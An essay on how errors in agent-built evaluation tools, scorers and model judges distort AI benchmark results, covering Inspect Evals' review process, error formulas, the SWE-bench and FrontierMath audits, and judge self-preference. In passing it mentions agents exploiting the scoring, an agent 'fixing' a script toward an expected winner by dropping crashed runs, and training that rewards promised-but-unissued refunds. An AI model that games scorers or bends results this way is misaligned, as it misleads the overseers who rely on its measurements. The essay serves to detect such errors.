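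The clearest measurement of how well review works on agent-written code is still Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, in which model reviewers did barely better than guessing. The benchmark audits look more promising partly because their models could compare an instruction with a reference solution and a scorer. There appears to be no comparable measurement of how well people review agent-built evaluation tools.

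### How Inspect Evals divides the work

Inspect Evals, Inspect's community library of evaluations, is a useful case because its contributors openly use coding agents. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends agents but requires a person to review and test all model-written production code before submitting it. A pull request (a proposed change to the code) opened by an agent must remain a draft until the contributor has reviewed it. Contributors must also write their own replies to the maintainers' comments.

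The maintainers believe from their experience that a person and an agent currently do better together than either does alone. They do not present this as a prediction about future agents.

Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the instructions that agents read, and Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* divide the work roughly as follows:

| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Check code quality, tests, data handling, scoring code and licences | Agent |
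| Check that the name, data and scorer fit what the evaluation claims to measure | Contributor, preferably with an agent |
| Look through traces for the causes of success and failure | Agent, with optional checks by the contributor |
| Run several models and compare the scores with published ones | Agent plans the runs, contributor starts them |
| Approve the change | Maintainer |

When an agent corrects an evaluation, it has to rate how well it understands each item on the checklist. If its confidence is high, it makes the correction. If its confidence is medium, it attempts the correction but records its questions in a separate file. If its confidence is low, it records the problem and leaves the item open. This gives the person a list of decisions to review, which agents seldom provide unless asked.

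By design, the agent that reviews a pull request only compares the changed code with the written standards and looks for gaps in the tests. It doesn't run the evaluation, so it can't tell whether the evaluation works. A person still has to approve the change.

The agent may also ignore older problems that the change hasn't touched or made worse. This keeps the comments relevant, but it makes some errors between components easy to miss. Suppose a developer changes the company's interface so that the label file keeps every submission. The new code is fine, but the unchanged script that joins labels to traces now counts some traces twice. The reviewer has to read that script to notice.

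Reading traces makes up for some of these gaps. A program called Inspect Scout uses models to look for five things by default:

- a summary of why the agent succeeded or failed
- failures caused by outside problems, such as a lost network connection
- correct answers rejected because of their format
- successes obtained by exploiting the scoring
- refusals on ethical or safety grounds

Contributors can add checks and decide whether a hit invalidates a success, a failure or both. The project recommends scanning at least 100 samples and considers an error rate of up to 10% good and 5% or less ideal. A company using this approach could add a check for finished conversations that the harness recorded as crashes.

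The comparison with published scores is a weaker safeguard. Contributors normally run three models from at least two providers on the whole dataset or on as many samples as $5 per model will buy, whichever is cheaper, with a minimum of 20 samples. At a pass rate of 60%, 20 samples give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the comparison would detect a scorer that rejects every answer but not one that rejects one in ten correct answers.

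### Why Inspect Evals restricted contributions

The project no longer applies this full process to new evaluations. According to Inspect Evals, new evaluations have been kept in separate repositories since May 2026, and the library now lists them in a register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on outside submissions as "fairly minimal", to keep the process easy. A listing in the register is therefore weaker evidence of quality than acceptance into the library used to be. Developers can still use the old checklist to review their own work.

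Inspect Evals has also restricted changes to existing evaluations. The notice in its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* release limits pull requests to contributors the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a problem should report it and upload logs that demonstrate it.

The notice doesn't give a reason for the new rule, but a shortage of reviewers is a plausible one. In *inspect evals*, their funding request on Manifund, the maintainers report that budget constraints and a tax change have reduced their capacity to the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, and that users complain about slow responses. They don't connect this with the rule, and there is no basis for treating the rule as evidence that agent-written contributions were bad. Asking for logs is also practical because a maintainer can see from a log what went wrong without first trusting somebody's code.

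### Self-review and separate review

Anthropic reports that models judge their own work leniently, and that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work. This is based on a developer's experience with agents that build software, and does not measure the error rate of evaluation tools. Sion and April similarly found that a fresh agent's tests caught faults that the builder's own tests missed.

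A sceptical reviewer can be unreliable because it rejects too much correct code. The strictest models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment rejected roughly half of the correct implementations. Suppose such a reviewer examines 100 scripts, of which 30 are wrong, and rejects 24 of the wrong ones and 35 of the correct ones. Only 41% of its 59 rejections would be justified. If the coding agent acted on all of them, it would change 35 correct scripts.

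Evaluators can limit this damage by asking reviewers for evidence instead of a verdict. A reviewer of the company's script should name a specific trace, the line of code that mishandles it and the effect on the pass rate. A person can check such a claim in a minute, and the coding agent can turn it into a test.

### Whether people need to understand the code

Some evaluators would prefer to write a specification, let the agent work until every test passes, and judge the tool by its behaviour without reading any of the code. The objection to this is especially serious in safety research, where the result may influence whether people trust an AI system.

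Part of the objection is that researchers rarely have a complete specification. They work out what they mean by "pass rate" when they have to decide how to treat a crash. If an agent makes that decision in code that nobody reads, the researchers may report a figure that measures something other than what they intended.

Repeated correction can also favour the result people expect. Suppose the company believes that B is better. If the first script puts A ahead, someone will ask the agent to look for a mistake, and the agent may "fix" the script by leaving out the crashes. Each correction may seem reasonable, but the company stops checking once a script puts B ahead. A person who understands the calculation can judge it regardless of which system wins.

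One argument for relying on tests with little review is that people miss errors when they read code. ScienceAgentBench's expert reviewers missed contradictions between an instruction and a few lines of code. Houlamy and colleagues' known-answer tests and the three-stage review of Harbor's ports caught errors that reading alone might have missed. Tests can also run after every change, while a reviewer may not reread code they have already approved. Luu's experience with fuzzers suggests that a model asked to write a random-input test often finds real bugs with fewer false alarms than a model asked to read the code.

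That argument is strongest when a test can detect a wrong answer. A chip maker has a detailed specification of each instruction, so a machine can check millions of random cases against it. The company has only one sentence about pass rates, so more testing would mostly confirm the agent's choices.

Review should also be more thorough where a mistake can do more harm, so the code that saves labels deserves a full reading even if the page layout code gets a lighter one.

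To review the script, a person needs to be able to explain whether each of the 400 traces enters the pass rate, which label it gets, and what the script divides by, but doesn't need to know every pandas function. A model can help by listing the lines of code that determine these things. The person should then choose a few awkward traces, including a crash and a changed label, and work out how the code handles them before looking at which system won.

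## How a tool error changes the conclusion

Tests and reviews usually leave some errors in the tools. The damage depends on how many verdicts an error changes, and on whether it changes them equally for both systems. A short formula covers tools that record wrong verdicts:

q = p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − c)

Here p is the true pass rate and q is the observed one. The tool records a share s of true passes as passes and a share c of true failures as failures. The first term represents the passes that the tool recorded correctly, and the second represents the failures that it recorded as passes.

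Suppose the tools handle A perfectly and report its true 59%. For B, whose true rate is 56%, the scorer wrongly accepts one failure in ten, so s is 1 and c is 0.9:

q = 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.604

B now leads A by 60.4% to 59%. Even a smaller error would put B ahead, because wrongly accepting seven of B's 88 failures would raise its count from 112 to 119, one more than A's 118.

The formula doesn't cover faults that drop or repeat runs, because they change the number of runs the script divides by. When the script left out B's crashed runs, the comparison reversed even though every verdict it recorded was correct.

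### Equal and unequal errors

If s and c are the same for both systems, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

q_A − q_B = (s + c − 1) × (p_A − p_B)

A scorer that accepts 10% of each system's failures reports 63.1% for A and 60.4% for B. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7, but A stays ahead. The order stays correct as long as s + c is greater than 1, meaning the tool records a pass more often for a true pass than for a true failure. A tool that swaps every verdict has s = c = 0 and would put B ahead, with 44% to A's 41%.

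A fault causes unequal errors when it depends on something the systems do differently. If the scorer can't read replies that contain emoji and B uses more emoji, s is lower for B. In the airline leaderboard, the scorer missed half of one scaffold's runs and almost none of the other's because the two ended conversations differently.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured an unequal error that reversed a real ranking. The measuring tool was a model judge, but the formula is the same. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

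| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge scores | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected separately for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma, s + c − 1 was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. A value of 0 means the verdicts carry no information.

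The fourth column solves the formula for p, giving p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1), and uses the same s and c for both models, estimated from one hand-labelled set. This made every comparison worse. The last column uses PPI++, which starts from the pass rate in a model's own hand-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's scores on the remaining answers. PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but the estimated lead was about three times too large.

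A coding error is easier to correct than a poor judge's mistakes. Once someone finds the error, the company can fix the script and rerun it on the stored files instead of estimating a correction.

A wrong score can also mislead when it isn't being compared with another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones (s = 0.9, c = 0.7). This judge overrates every system whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates every system above that, so weak and strong systems look more alike than they are.

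### Tool error and chance

Sampling error is the part of a result that depends on which tasks happened to be in the test and how the runs happened to go. The standard error of the difference between two pass rates is:

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

With 200 tasks per system, this is 4.9 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. More tasks reduce it, but they do nothing about a scorer that accepts 10% of B's failures:

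| Tasks per system | A's lead with a correct tool (95% interval) | A's lead with the faulty tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 ± 9.7 | −1.4 ± 9.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.9 | −1.4 ± 1.9 |
| 20,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | −1.4 ± 1.0 |

At 5,000 tasks, a correct tool would show that A is better, while the faulty one gives an inconclusive result. At 20,000, the faulty tool gives strong statistical evidence that the worse system is better. The bias is 4.4 points in every row.

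These margins treat the two sets of runs as independent. Since A and B attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would usually give a narrower margin. If A alone passed 30 of the 200 tasks and B alone passed 24, the margin would be 7.2 points, still more than twice the lead.

Even if every tool is perfect, the company has found no reliable difference between A and B with 200 tasks, so it should be cautious about its result.

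### How many records to check by hand

The direct way to find wrong verdicts is to pick records at random, read the stored traces and compare each recorded verdict with the right one. If a fault affects 2% of records, a check of 50 misses all of them with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The numbers for other faults follow from the same calculation:

| Share of records with the fault | Chance that a check of 50 finds none | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
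|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

If a check of n records finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, or about 5% for 60 records and 1% for 300.

If a check of 60 traces from a file of 400 finds no errors, as many as 18 verdicts in the file could still be wrong. Seven would be enough to put B ahead if they all favoured B, so the check isn't enough to confirm a small lead. It would be ample for a 20-point lead.

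The company is more likely to detect a scoring fault with the same number of checks if it samples the records where the fault is concentrated. Suppose the scorer wrongly passes 10% of B's failures in a large evaluation. The fault affects about 2% of all records, so a random check of 60 has a 26% chance of missing it. But it affects 7% of B's recorded passes, so a random check of 60 of those has only a 1% chance of missing it. Checking recorded passes and recorded failures separately for each system takes more work in total, but it also shows whether the scorer's error rates differ between systems.

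Measuring a fault precisely takes more records than finding it. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 gives a raw score of 30%. Getting a 95% interval less than 10 points wide for the corrected score then takes about 200 hand-labelled records, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. By their interval formula, a raw score near 60%, like the company's, would take more than 600. They recommend starting with a pilot of about ten true passes and ten true failures, then adding more records of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

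### Rare types of record

A random sample mostly contains ordinary records, and software faults often affect unusual ones. B's 20 crashed runs are 5% of the traces, so a random sample of 50 will include two or three of them on average. If the tools mishandle ten of the 20, the sample will contain none of those ten about a quarter of the time. Reading all 20 crashed runs takes a few minutes and covers all ten.

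The same applies to traces with emoji before a marked passage, traces with a changed label, and conversations that ended in a transfer to a person. The company should list such types before checking, then check every record of the very rare types and a separate sample of the others. It must not include these extra records in the general error rate, because it chose them for being risky. If crashes are 5% of runs and half of them are wrong, they add 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

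All of these calculations assume that the checker recognises every error they see. If a person notices only half of the wrong verdicts, a 2% fault is as hard to detect as a 1% fault would be for a perfect checker, and a check of 50 misses it about 61% of the time. The history of published benchmarks suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate task. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious problems with the tests or task description in 59.4% of the 138.

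In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Such tests lower s in the formula.

The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model found them hard. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score had reached 80.9%. Part of the apparent slowdown in progress could therefore have come from the tests.

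Some models did pass tasks of this kind, however. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function name that the tests require, so the fault probably favoured models that had memorised more of the answers.

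OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

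Some of these errors made tests reject correct solutions, while others made tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. The best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 30% of tasks that were broken had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have passed some of them.

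*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set and estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This estimate may be lower partly because it excludes tasks with tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro but didn't publish corrected scores for either benchmark. The audits cast doubt on earlier claims about progress, but without corrected scores, readers can't tell what should replace those claims or which models would have ranked differently.

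### Epoch AI's corrected FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected its FrontierMath benchmark and rescored models. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the benchmark's problems, which are very difficult and have definite answers that a program can check. In second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI had found errors in about one problem in 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review assisted by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gave the final count:

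| Set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The earlier 5% and the later 42% may be based on different definitions of an error, and the benchmark grew between the two reviews. But the gap is far too large to be explained by sampling chance. The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors in the problems they checked, which is plausible when a problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

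Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. This matches the formula's result for an error that affects all models equally. A wrong answer key rejects the right answer from every model, so it lowers all scores but rarely changes their order.

Neither organisation attributes these defects to coding agents. OpenAI traces many of the problems in SWE-bench Pro to bug reports and tests that developers wrote for one another, not for an evaluation. The corrections show how far a measurement error can distort published results and how long it can last, but not whether coding agents or people make more of these errors.

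### One model family as builder, judge and subject

If the company's coding agent, its automatic judge and system B all run on models from one provider, shared errors could favour B. The agent may build tools that suit B's typical outputs, the judge may score B too generously, and both may miss B's mistakes.

Researchers have measured the judge's leniency most directly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges, using criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas". Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly accept their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models.

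A judge that accepts 10% of A's failures and 15% of B's would score A at 63.1% and B at 62.6%, so A would still lead. If it accepted 20% and 30%, B would lead by 69.2% to 67.2%. B's error rate is 1.5 times A's in both cases, so a report should give the error rates themselves as well as any ratio. On a coding benchmark, for example, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to accept its own failures, but 97% of all its verdicts were correct.

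Not every judge shows this bias. On "no commas" tasks, Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference in only two of the 12 judges. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, but both Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no detectable family bias in a DeepSeek judge, which scored every model family higher than a Gemini judge did, by about the same amount.

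Other results do suggest that models favour answers from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight anonymized medical answers. On average, models placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than other models did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how much the preference extends to other models in the family. *Play Favorites* (2025) notes that a model's high score for its own answer can be deserved, which is why these studies need an outside comparison.

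The closest experiment to a model building its own measuring tool concerns translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages with little training data, translate all the texts into English and judge the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average when it both wrote the texts and judged the results. The next table shows how many places higher each model came in its own ranking of the three than in the other two models' rankings:

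| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts, with an independent program scoring the translations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found that each model relies on its own stock patterns when it writes in these languages, and translates those patterns well. A coding agent could similarly write a scorer that recognises the polite closing phrase its own model family tends to use but misses those of other models. This is an argument by analogy, because the models in the experiment wrote test material, not software, and nobody seems to have tested whether agent-built tools favour the agent's own family.

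### Why another provider's model is only a partial remedy

Using a judge from another provider removes direct self-preference, but models from different providers still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often.

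If a judge and the system it grades share a misconception, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider, and underrated stronger ones. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use this formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

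n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

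A tool error can also make a chance difference look like a real one. When ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, a coding agent could easily write a script that treats the votes as 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, that calculation gave a significant difference where the correct one, with one observation per pair, did not.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges made nearly all the same confident errors as Jev, a specialised decision model. A better remedy is a sample of labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

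### Faulty labels as training data

Evaluators often reuse labels to train the next model, which can train the model to repeat behaviour that the scorer wrongly passes. Suppose the scorer passes a conversation whenever B promises a refund, even if B never issues it. If conversations with these unissued refunds make up 10% of B's failures, the scorer reports a pass rate of 60.4% when the true rate is 56%. The company then trains B on the conversations that passed, which reinforces promising refunds without issuing them. If such conversations grow to 30% of B's failures, the same scorer reports 69.2%. The company would see an improvement of almost nine points, even though the true pass rate is still 56%.

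Scattered random errors should do less harm, because they give the model no consistent pattern to learn.

All of this is argued rather than tested. Hossain and colleagues note that judges' decisions already serve as training signals, and Pombal and colleagues warn of a loop in which models learn to satisfy their own preferences, but neither group trained a model on faulty labels and measured the result. The mechanism is still plausible enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort: keeping a set of hand-checked records that the company never uses for training, and scoring them without the suspect tool.

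### What a published result should disclose

Readers can judge the risk of a tool error only if the people who publish a result describe the tools. Epoch AI's page for FrontierMath is a good model for the technical part, with the full prompt, the token and time limits, the software library versions, a link to the code and a dated list of corrections. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a setting that lets a run continue when 2% of its samples fail. Epoch AI notes that this is usually well within the standard error. That is reasonable for one score, but if all the failures fell on one system, they could account for two thirds of a 3-point lead. Reports should therefore also give the number of failed samples for each system.

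The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a further check. Before testing other models, the Center reproduced a score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also documented its hardware. Matching a published score can't reveal a fault that both harnesses share, such as a broken task.

For model judges, Fiedler recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, which hand labels the correction used, and how the judge's error rates differ between the compared models. If those error rates look bad, researchers should weaken their claim rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

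An evaluator who used a coding agent should add:

- which model wrote each tool, which model judged, and whether either belongs to the same family as an evaluated system
- what counts as a pass, what the script divides by, and how it treats crashes and missing labels
- the graded fraction for each system
- how many records a person checked, how they were chosen, and how many errors turned up for each system and each rare type
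- the version of the tools, with known errors and any scores that changed after a correction

The company's report could then read:

> System A passed 118 of 200 tasks (59.0%) and System B passed 112 (56.0%), counting B's 20 crashed runs as failures. The 95% interval for A's lead is −6.7 to 12.7 percentage points. Two people labelled all 380 finished traces. A coding agent wrote the harness, the interface and the script. We compared 60 labelled verdicts per system with the stored traces, also checked all 20 crashed runs, and found no errors. We could still have missed seven or eight wrong verdicts per system, which is enough to change which system leads.
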